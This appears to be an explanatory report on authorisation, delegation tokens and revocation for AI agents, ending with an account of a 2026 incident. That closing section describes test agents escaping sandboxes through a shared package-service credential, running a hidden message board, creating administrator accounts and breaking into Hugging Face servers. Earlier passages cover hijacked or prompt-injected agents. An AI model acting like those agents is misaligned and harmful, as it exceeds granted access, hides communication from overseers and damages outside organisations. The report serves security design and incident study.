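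One task can require several authorisation decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone.

### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

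Dana's assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier's agent, which has no access to her calendar, asks why Thursday is impossible. The assistant looks up the day and replies that Dana has a hospital appointment. The calendar service allows the lookup because the assistant's credential is valid. The disclosure requires no hidden instructions, and the supplier may not have wanted the information.

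Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler's user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. Capabilities are harder to apply to the assistant, because the harness would have to determine that the lookup was for the supplier's agent rather than for Dana, and the model core's output may be the only evidence of that.

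### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth covers the first link in the chain, from a person to a program. To give the assistant access to her calendar, Dana logs in on the calendar company's own page and approves a scope, which is a named set of permissions such as "read calendar". The company's authorisation server then issues an access token, which the assistant can use without Dana present. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request.

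Basic OAuth lets the calendar service verify that a program has Dana's permission, but provides little information about the agent or its task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens that supply this information. The tokens build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which an identity provider confirms who a user is.

| Token | Whom it identifies | What it contains |
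|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Dana | The identity provider's signed information about her |
| Agent-ID token | The assistant | Its identifier, and possibly its abilities and known limitations |
| Delegation token | Both, through references to the other two tokens | The limits on what the assistant may do for Dana, and when the permission expires |

Dana signs the delegation token, so a service can check that she authorised this particular agent. The service may also need information about the agent's known limitations. In an example from South and colleagues, a text-only medical agent logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials and makes a diagnosis without the video evidence. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

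The proposal is a design without measurements, and it focuses on the link between a person and an agent. *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a competing protocol, notes that OAuth-based delegation schemes do not force permissions to narrow at each step of a longer chain of agents.

### Each link can only narrow the grant

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on all or part of the authority it received, but never more. Let S₀ be the set of operations that Dana may authorise, and let S₁ to Sₙ be the sets that successive agents receive. The chain must satisfy

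Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

where ⊆ means that every operation in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

| Set | Holder | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Dana | See free delivery times, see appointment details, add appointments, read mail, send mail, pay invoices |
| S₁ | Dana's assistant | See free delivery times, see appointment details, add appointments, read mail, send mail |
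| S₂ | The supplier's agent | See free delivery times |
| S₃ | The supplier's route planner | See free delivery times on Friday |

If the supplier's agent tried to let the route planner see appointment details, S₃ would no longer be a subset of S₂. The calendar service should then reject the request, even though the assistant, earlier in the chain, has permission to see them.

The example works only if the calendar service can separate free times from appointment details. If "read calendar" is its only scope, the assistant should work out the free times itself and send a list of them in a message. The supplier's agent then receives the times without any authority over the calendar, but the list goes out of date as soon as Dana makes another appointment.

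*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) applies attenuation to signed documents called delegation grants. A verifier checks the signature, expiry and scope of every grant and confirms that the chain starts from a trusted party. Each grant is also tied to a key, so someone who copies the grant can't use it without the matching private key. These checks cover only the authority passed through the chain. If the supplier's agent already has another credential for Dana's calendar, a narrow grant doesn't take that credential away.

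### When agents share a credential

Attenuation doesn't help if the assistant forwards its own calendar token. The supplier's agent could then see Dana's appointment details and add entries, and the calendar's log would record everything under the assistant's name. If Dana cancelled the token, she would cut off both agents. The supplier's agent could also forward the token again without Dana's knowledge.

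Letting an agent use a person's own account is even riskier, because the account usually has more permissions. Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, warn that a hijacked agent can then use any tool the person can. Investigators can't tell which actions were the agent's, companies may be unable to trace automated decisions for regulators, and the agent's usage adds to the person's bills and counts against their quotas.

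### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents a different protocol that is also called the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP). It records the whole chain of delegation in one token, which grows as agents pass on authority. In Dana's case, it would work like this:

1. Dana's software signs the first block of the token. The block contains her identity, the assistant's permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
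2. When the assistant delegates to the supplier's agent, it adds a signed block that names both agents, narrows the permissions and states a purpose.
3. The supplier's agent attaches the token to its request to the calendar's MCP server. The server looks up the public keys, checks the signatures and tests the request against the limits in every block.
4. After the work, the supplier's agent can add a final block with a hash of the result and the cost.

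The token travels in a header of the web request with MCP, and in the data that accompanies the task with A2A. One token can therefore record a chain that uses both protocols. With A2A, the receiving agent also checks that it is the one named in the last delegation. AIP also has a compact token for a single step, and agents can't extend this token.

The final block is only the agent's own account of its work, so a dishonest agent can sign a false result. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party check the result and add a second signature, but doesn't require that signature.

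AIP expresses its limits in Datalog, a small language for logical rules. *InterSAGE* objects that this requires every verifier to run a Datalog engine. A malicious token could also contain rules that take a long time to evaluate. Prakash recommends using only four standard rule templates, which avoids this problem, and limits more complex rules to 1,000 rounds of evaluation.

#### Overhead and attack tests

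Prakash found that AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to an MCP call. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Each delegation added 340–380 bytes to the token, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. The cryptography is therefore unlikely to slow agents down noticeably. However, all the agents and servers ran on one computer, so the figures leave out the time needed to fetch another company's keys over the internet. The tests also didn't compare AIP with OAuth.

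AIP rejected all 600 simulated attacks, 100 of each of six types. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four types: use of a tool outside the granted permissions, an expired token, a signature from the wrong key and an altered token. They did not stop an agent from delegating too many times or from leaving the purpose blank.

This evidence is closer to six passed software tests than to 600, because repeating the same fixed check 100 times adds little. Also, the two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that the ordinary tokens didn't have. Any text satisfies the purpose rule, even if it is false.

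None of the tests involved an agent that misused permissions it had been granted, which Prakash says the token cannot prevent. Like SAGA, AIP would therefore accept a hijacked agent's requests if they stayed within the agent's scope. A thief who copied a token might also be able to use it until it expired, usually within an hour, unless another protection prevented this.

In the protocol, an agent with a web address publishes an identity document that contains its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. This signature would not reliably expose a forgery if an attacker took over the website, although Prakash argues that it would. As with a forged Agent Card, the attacker could sign the document with a new key, and only a verifier that already had the real key would detect the forgery.

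#### Other protocols called AIP

Prakash's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in March, describes the same design as the paper. Singla's draft of the same name (2026) describes a separate protocol based on decentralised identifiers and registries. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's protocol uses a registry and a proxy that allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval. Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) adds a trust score based partly on an agent's past behaviour. Fane acknowledges that other drafts use the same abbreviation.

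All four are drafts by individuals, not IETF standards, so two products advertised as supporting "AIP" may be unable to read each other's tokens.

### What scopes leave out

Every check in a chain can succeed even though the result is something Dana would have forbidden.

#### Conditions that get lost

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy specifies both the document and the recipient, but the credential only grants permission to send mail. The mail service would therefore also deliver the summary to Bob or a different document to Alice. Checking the credential's signature more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because the credential is genuine.

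They express the requirement as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the policy the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E* gives the effects those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls allow delivery to Bob, which the policy doesn't permit, so they fail the requirement.

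A mail service could also check the recipient and the exact document. Other conditions are too vague to check this way. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as making a folder read-only, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". They recommend relying on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them. However, an agent can still use a permitted resource for the wrong purpose.

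#### Permitted actions that add up

Attenuation compares each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it in the chain, so it doesn't limit what several agents can do together. Suppose Dana lets her assistant spend up to $50 on extra milk, and the assistant gives two purchasing agents a token each, both with a $50 ceiling. Neither ceiling exceeds the assistant's own, so AIP accepts both tokens, and Dana may have to pay $100. With *k* agents and a ceiling of *B* each, the total could reach *kB*. Prakash states that AIP's budgets are ceilings for single tokens and leaves limiting the total to the software that runs the agents.

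Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it buys anything. The system must check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last $50. A shared record removes one of AIP's advantages, that a service can check a token without contacting a central server. Repeated attempts are also difficult to track. If an order times out, an agent may try again with another tool or split the order in two, and the record may not show that these attempts are for the same purchase.

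#### Scopes that a model selects

In some systems a model helps select the scopes. Zhou and Zhang describe one that issues a token with the permissions that best match the meaning of the task description. If such a system gave the supplier's agent access to appointment details when it needed only free times, attenuation would stop later agents from gaining more access but wouldn't correct the original mistake.

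South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. The review helps only if the user can spot an error in the rules.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on which plan the model chooses. Dana's assistant could find her free times with a script in its sandbox, or it could send her whole calendar to an online scheduling service. The second plan may need all its permissions, so removing unused ones wouldn't reveal that the first plan discloses much less. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none.

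### Approving each operation

The harness can instead ask Dana to approve each important action once its details are known. In SUDP, a system that Zhou and Zhang review, her approval would apply to one precisely described operation, and a separate program with the necessary credentials would carry out only that operation. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, proposes a similar scheme for payments. The approval covers a hash of the payee, amount and other details, so changing any of them requires a new approval.

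This deals with many of the conditions that a scope leaves out, because Dana can check the recipient and the content herself. It is less reliable when the problem comes from several actions combined. She might approve two reasonable orders for milk an hour apart without realising that the second duplicates the first, unless the request also shows what the assistant has already bought.

The main drawback is that approvals interrupt Dana. If the assistant takes 40 such actions a day and she needs 15 seconds to read each request, she spends ten minutes a day on approvals. A greater danger is that she stops reading them, as Claude Code's users tended to do when requests accumulated. Slow approvals also conflict with short-lived tokens, because a token that lasts 30 minutes may expire before Dana sees the request. Singla addresses this problem with a separate approval record.

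Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing interruptions by grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. South and colleagues would use fixed rules for common actions and ask the user about rare or sensitive ones. Dana might approve a week's delivery times at once but confirm each change of address separately. But an approval for a group of actions is a scope, so it can leave out a condition that Dana would have noticed if she had reviewed each action.

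## How is an agent's identity revoked, and when does it take effect?

Suppose Dana discovers that a planted note has made her assistant send orders to a stranger, and she wants to end its access at once. She can shut down the virtual machine in seconds. But the stranger may have copied the assistant's credentials, and agents the assistant gave work to may have credentials of their own.

### Five acts called revocation

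People use the word "revocation" for at least five acts, and each leaves something working.

| Act | What it stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | The agent's next action | The agent's credentials, copies of them, and other agents it has delegated to |
| Disabling the account | New logins | Tokens from earlier logins, at services that don't check the account again |
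| Invalidating a token | Requests with that token | The grant that lets the agent get a new token, and all its other credentials |
| Replacing a signing key | New signatures with the old key, at services that have the new one | The old key at services that still trust it, and tokens the agent already has |
| Withdrawing a delegation | Authority that depends on that delegation | Authority from the agent's other delegations |

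*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an operator stops an agent's process without revoking its sub-agents' credentials. A coding assistant starts producing insecure changes after sending out 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The operator shuts down the assistant, but the sub-agents continue to submit and release bad code because their tokens last an hour. Deochake calls these sub-agents "zombie agents".

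The right act depends on the reason for revoking. If Dana changes coffee supplier, she can withdraw the old supplier's delegation. If a thief has copied her assistant's private key, she has to replace the key and invalidate any tokens the thief obtained with it. A new key would do little about the planted note, because the assistant would still follow the note, using the new key.

### Expiry, lists, checks and notices

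A service needs some way to tell that the owner has withdrawn a credential. The issuer can make each token last only a few minutes and stop renewing it after a withdrawal (short expiry), publish the current status of many tokens in one file (a status list), or notify the service directly (a pushed notice). The service can also ask the issuer about a particular token (an online check).

| Method | Delay | Load | Privacy | If the connection to the issuer fails |
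|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Up to the token's remaining lifetime | Frequent renewals | The issuer sees renewals but not each use | Tokens work until they expire, then honest agents lose access too |
| Status list | Until the issuer updates the list and the service fetches it | One download covers many tokens | The issuer sees the download but not which token the service is checking | The service can use its saved copy for a while |
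| Online check | Almost none if the service checks every use | One request per check | The issuer can see where and when the agent uses its token | The service must refuse the token or accept it unchecked |
| Pushed notice | The time the notice takes to arrive | One message per service for each revocation | The issuer needs to know which services to notify | The token works until a later notice arrives or the token expires |

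Refusing every unchecked token would stop Dana's assistant from working whenever the issuer has a fault, but accepting them would let a thief keep using a stolen token by blocking the service's connection to the issuer. When a service can't check a token, it might reasonably refuse payments but still let the assistant look up opening hours.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a common format for status lists, which is due to become an IETF standard. The lists are meant to scale to millions of tokens and support offline use. A field called "ttl" (time to live) sets how long a service can keep a copy of the list before it should fetch a new one. With a ttl of 15 minutes, a service could accept a token for up to 15 minutes after the issuer has marked it as invalid.

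Online checks can reveal less than they usually do. The architecture that Saavedra Martinez proposes requires that a status check reveal neither whom the credential describes nor which service is checking it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't show how much overhead this requirement would add.

#### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake proposes a method that doesn't require the service to contact anyone. A parent agent regularly signs a short message with the current time period, called a heartbeat. Its sub-agents must include a recent heartbeat whenever they authenticate. The service checks it with its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agents can no longer authenticate after at most

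*W* + Δ + ε

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε allows for differences between clocks. With the recommended interval of ten seconds, the worst case is 40 seconds. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all the sub-agents lost access within the calculated limit.

Deochake reports that this is 90 times shorter than with OAuth. The comparison assumes an OAuth token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a service that never checks it online. Forty seconds is only 7.5 times shorter than the lifetime of the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers.

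The method also cuts off honest sub-agents when a lost connection keeps heartbeats from reaching them, because a service can't tell this from a stopped parent. Deochake reports that measures such as grace periods and delivery over several routes reduce wrongful refusals to 0.01%, even when the network loses many messages. The method doesn't help while a hijacked parent is still running, since the parent keeps producing valid heartbeats. Someone who stole the parent's heartbeat key could also forge heartbeats.

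#### Limits on the number of operations

A one-minute delay in revocation matters more for a fast agent than for a person. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) multiplies an agent's speed by its token's lifetime to get the number of operations it can carry out after a revocation. With a 60-second token, a person who makes one request a second could make 60 unauthorised requests, and an agent that makes 100 a second could make 6,000.

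Parakhin suggests that a credential should instead expire after a fixed number of operations. He simulated an agent that carries out 100 operations per time step. The agent carried out 500 unauthorised operations when a pushed revocation notice took five steps to arrive, 6,000 when its token lasted 60 steps, and 50 when its credential was limited to 50 operations. These results mostly follow from the settings, since 100 × 5 = 500 and 100 × 60 = 6,000. The agent carried out 2,400 under a method he calls "check-on-use", which implies a delay of 24 steps rather than a fresh check before each operation.

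An operation limit works however fast the agent acts, but it doesn't limit how long the token can be used. A thief who steals a token with 50 unused operations could save them for months. A token therefore also needs an expiry time, and SAGA's tokens have both. If each agent in a chain has its own operation limit, the limits add up, as spending ceilings do.

### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the compromise until the compromised authority stops working everywhere. It starts with detection (*D*), the time until someone notices the compromise, and decision (*C*), the time until someone orders the revocation. After that, a service accepts the credential until a notice arrives or the credential expires, whichever comes first. If propagation takes time *P* and the credential has remaining validity *V*, the window for that service is

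*D* + *C* + min(*P*, *V*)

The window for the whole agent is the longest window among the services. A service that receives no notices and makes no checks has an infinite *P*, so its window ends only when the credential expires. A password with no expiry date has an infinite *V*, so its window ends only when the service receives notice of the change or checks for it.

Suppose an attacker takes over Dana's assistant at six on Friday evening. Dana notices at nine on Monday morning and takes 20 minutes to work out what happened and order the revocation. Her calendar receives a notice within five seconds. The supplier's shop doesn't receive notices, and the assistant's latest token there is valid for another 40 minutes. The attacker's window at the shop is therefore 64 hours, made up of 63 hours for detection, 20 minutes for the decision and 40 minutes of remaining token validity. Five-minute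 tokens would have shortened it by at least 35 minutes, or about 1%.

Most research on revocation addresses propagation and remaining validity, which matter most when someone notices the problem quickly. Deochake assumes that separate monitoring detects the misbehaviour, and Parakhin starts counting unauthorised operations when revocation begins. An owner like Dana might gain more from a daily list of unusual orders than from faster revocation notices.

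### How a 60-minute token can last three hours

Delegation can extend how long access remains valid. The IETF's *RFC 8693* standardises token exchange, in which a program gives an authorisation server one token and receives another. Some other systems let an agent create the next agent's token itself.

Suppose the supplier's agent receives a 60-minute token at noon, and Dana revokes her original grant a minute later. None of the services in the chain receives notice. Just before its token expires, the supplier's agent creates a new 60-minute token for a route planner, and the route planner later does the same for a driver's agent.

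| Agent | Receives its token | Token expires if each gets a fresh hour | Token expires if no child may outlast its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | 12:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Route planner | 12:59 | 13:59 | 13:00 |
| Driver's agent | 13:58 | 14:58 | No token, because the planner's has expired |

The driver's agent can therefore use Dana's authority for almost three hours after she revoked it, although no token lasts longer than one hour. A chain of *n* agents with tokens that each last *L* can extend the authority to almost *nL*. If agents can also pass tokens back to earlier agents, the authority may never end. The remedy is to attenuate time as well as permissions by giving each new token an expiry time no later than its parent's. Dana's authority then lasts at most one hour after she revokes it, no matter how many agents are in the chain.

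An issuer that tracks the whole chain can end it sooner. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* describes how the company's identity platform records which token came from which. Revoking a token invalidates only that token and the ones derived from it. The platform can do this because it issues all the tokens. If the route planner had a token from another company's server, Dana's revocation would have to reach that server too.

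### How long do agents' credentials last in practice?

Deochake gives typical lifetimes of 15–60 minutes for OAuth access tokens, 5–15 minutes for short-lived certificates and about an hour for SPIFFE credentials. These are settings for well-managed systems, and independent measurements of how long organisations let their agents' credentials last are hard to find.

The closest evidence is about which kinds of credentials organisations use. Otsuka and colleagues report a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared API keys for agents, while others let agents inherit credentials designed for people. An API key often works until somebody replaces it, so it may stay valid for months or years.

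Many organisations may not know which credentials they would need to revoke. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, where they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. That count includes ordinary programs as well as agents, and it doesn't show how many identities are still in use.

### Withdrawing one of several delegations

An agent can receive the same permission from several other agents. Suppose Dana lets both her coffee supplier's agent and her bakery's agent see when she is free to take deliveries. Both companies use the same haulage firm, so both agents delegate to its route planner, which passes the times to a driver's agent. Dana then changes coffee supplier and withdraws the permission she gave the old supplier's agent.

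The route planner should keep its access, because the bakery still needs it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a general rule. They draw the agents as points and the delegations as arrows, starting from a trusted source such as Dana. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose access are

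*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that the paths lead to, and the backslash means "without". A program finds every agent reachable from Dana, removes the arrow and searches again. The agents missing from the second search lose access. In this case, only the coffee supplier's agent loses access.

Simpler rules can remove too much access or too little. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation would also remove the route planner and the driver's agent, so the bakery's deliveries would stop. If the bakery's delegation didn't exist, a system that cuts off only agents in the coffee supplier's own company would leave the route planner, which belongs to another company, with access that nobody still authorises.

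#### VERA's tests

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a popular tool for connecting agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which had an agent with more than one source of authority, and simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation was correct in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one organisation was correct in 49.0%. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another valid delegation, VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation never did.

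Liu and colleagues counted a result as correct if it followed VERA's own rule, so VERA's perfect score shows that the software works as designed, but not that the rule suits every owner. The test workflows were also artificial. Liu and colleagues found agents with several incoming connections in 31 of 47 graphs from open-source applications, but those graphs show the order in which steps can run, which isn't necessarily how permissions pass between agents.

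When an owner withdraws several delegations at once, a correct system removes them all first and then searches the graph once. Suppose Dana withdraws both the supplier's and the bakery's delegations, which leaves the route planner with no authority. A system that examines each withdrawal separately will find each time that the other delegation still supports the planner, and will leave its access in place. In random graphs with 80 agents, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

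VERA also lets a service check which agents keep or lose access without asking a central authority. The service receives a signed path for each agent that keeps access, a signed list of incoming delegations for each agent that loses it, and a signed list of all agents. If someone leaves out a delegation to make an agent appear cut off, the lists no longer match. For 2,000 agents, finding which ones keep or lose access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the proof's signatures took less than half a second.

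VERA's rule suits an owner who wants to end one relationship. If an attacker has taken over the route planner, Dana needs the planner itself cut off, even though the bakery's delegation to it is valid. A task that needs approval from two people also requires a different rule, because one remaining approval isn't enough. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation, so a service that hasn't received it will still accept the old authority.

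### When is a revocation complete?

Companies often check an agent's tool calls at gateways, programs that sit in front of the tools and keep a local copy of the agent's permissions, so a revocation has to reach every gateway. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
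| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving server has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the new rule and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect at any gateway during a set period |

Under their definition, a revocation is complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold for a fixed list of gateways. Evidence up to C3 can't establish this. Two systems can both store the notice and have identical records up to C3, even though only one has stopped the agent because the other has a broken connection between the receiving server and a gateway.

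#### The gateway experiments

The team built such a system on 16 cloud machines with eight gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receiving servers, which each controlled four gateways. After each revocation, a program attempted the same 225 calls, each of which would create a file or database entry. The team then blocked only the connection between one receiving server and its gateways, and later restored it. They did this 30 times, then repeated the whole experiment on a second set of machines.

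A separate test used a live agent with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's access was revoked after its first tool call, and it was left to decide how to continue.

| Calls allowed after revocation | Normal delivery | Connection blocked | Connection restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calls, in each of the two experiments | 0 of 6,750 | 3,360 of 6,750 | 0 of 6,750 |
| Live agent | 0 of 31 | 344 of 344 | 0 of 8 |

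Every fixed call that the gateways allowed took effect. Throughout the fault, the receiving server had acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. The live agent's 344 calls made 145 changes to files and databases. It made far fewer calls under normal delivery, partly because some runs ended soon after the first refusal.

The 3,360 allowed calls are 49.78% of the total because the team had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the four gateways that it cut off, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment proves that access can still work after a revocation notice has been stored, and it locates the fault, but it can't show how often such faults happen in real companies. The live test is also small, with ten tasks and one model, and the agent passed the task's final check in only 4 of 60 runs.

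#### Repairing a missed notice

Sending the notice by a second route doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Keycloak can push notices to a server or let the server collect them, and both methods worked when the rest of the path was intact. But once a server acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and stops holding it for collection. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend retrying when receipts from the gateways are missing.

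More reliable delivery also requires more messages. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways and 20% of the notices suppressed, pushed notices with a separate repair process allowed 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log. With 50% suppressed, the repair process allowed only 1.7 calls per gateway but used 9.5 messages per gateway, above the team's limit of 8.1. Checking the log used 6.0 messages per gateway.

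Even a revocation that is complete under this definition covers only the listed gateways and the calls made during the test period. A forgotten gateway could still accept the old permission. Dana can't ask for receipts from machines she doesn't know about, but she can try the old credential at each service she remembers and check that it fails.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation stops an agent from using its authority in the future. If Dana's assistant has already sent her appointments to a stranger, changing its credentials won't get them back. Copies in her own systems also remain readable. Zhou and Zhang point out that a saved result can remain after the agent loses access to the source, so Dana would need separate rules for what the assistant may do with calendar data in its notes.

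A queued action may still go ahead after revocation if the service accepted it while the credential was valid. Suppose the assistant ordered 40 litres of milk for tomorrow and the connection failed before a confirmation arrived. Revoking its access prevents it from trying again, but Dana still doesn't know whether the shop accepted the order. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording such requests and treating the money as possibly spent until the shop reports the outcome. Some services can cancel a pending request, some can only report its status, and others can do neither. A refund can make up for an unwanted purchase, but there is no equivalent remedy for leaked information.

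Child agents may continue because they run on other machines and have their own credentials. Invalidating those credentials stops requests that use them, but the agents can still work locally with data they already have. Dana therefore also has to stop their processes, which she can do only for agents she controls.

New credentials don't correct altered memory either. If Dana issues them before she removes the false supplier address, the assistant may use a valid token to send the next order to the same stranger.

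The hardest items to find are credentials that the attacker created elsewhere. With access to the assistant's mailbox, an attacker could have reset the password for the supplier's shop, created an API key there and set up a rule that forwards incoming mail. None of these depends on the mailbox password, so they keep working after it is replaced. They don't appear in the graph of delegations, because nobody delegated them, so Dana has to look for them in each service's list of keys, connected programs and forwarding rules.

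## What happened when agents crossed their boundaries in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September, Anthropic and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Those models could reach the internet without escaping because somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

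Two long reports, both published on 26 August, describe the first incident. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and the reasoning text they produced. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

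### The test and the package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret value called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this work, to measure their full ability.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

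Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. The containers installed software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran internally. Many of the agents had the same credential for it.

### A message board in May

The agents first messaged one another on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it saved a note on Artifactory asking any other agent with the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. They didn't need to exploit a flaw in Artifactory, because the shared credential let every agent write there.

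On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory, and some information from the message board, to make the service contact the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about the same time. OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July in its introduction, but that was only the first escape after OpenAI had rebuilt the service.

Other agents, which had limited web access for a different task, found six Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public. The agents used these credentials to write to Hugging Face on the same day. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack, but it was an early example of the same behaviour.

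### Warnings and a partial clean-up

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access, then created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

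The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. While restoring it, responders discovered the unauthorised accounts. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean copy on 6 July. They also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The clean-up dealt with the administrator access but not the message board. Agents could still create folders in the new copy, and the service could still contact the internet. OpenAI reports that responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that incident-response leaders did not know about it or recognise its importance.

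### From the internet to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). By the afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them found the board, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

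On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. As with Claude Cowork's allow-list, the weak point was a service the agent had permission to use. Agents also took over a container that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for later attacks. Modal says its platform was not compromised.

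On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private settings, which included production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, agents were running their own commands on those servers.

Around 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

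Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The count includes actions from before the break-in, presumably because Hugging Face recovered many of the actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used.

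Much of the activity ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the outside investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process ended these runs, but they don't know which. It was probably not a deliberate defence, since OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

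### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Agents running a different unreleased model had found key material from the earlier attacks in a part of the service's storage that required no login. The material included a signing key and code for using it, so the agents could issue themselves new administrator credentials. They then took control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

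Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing the accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone with the signing key could still create valid credentials. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised systems and later removed Artifactory from this research environment.
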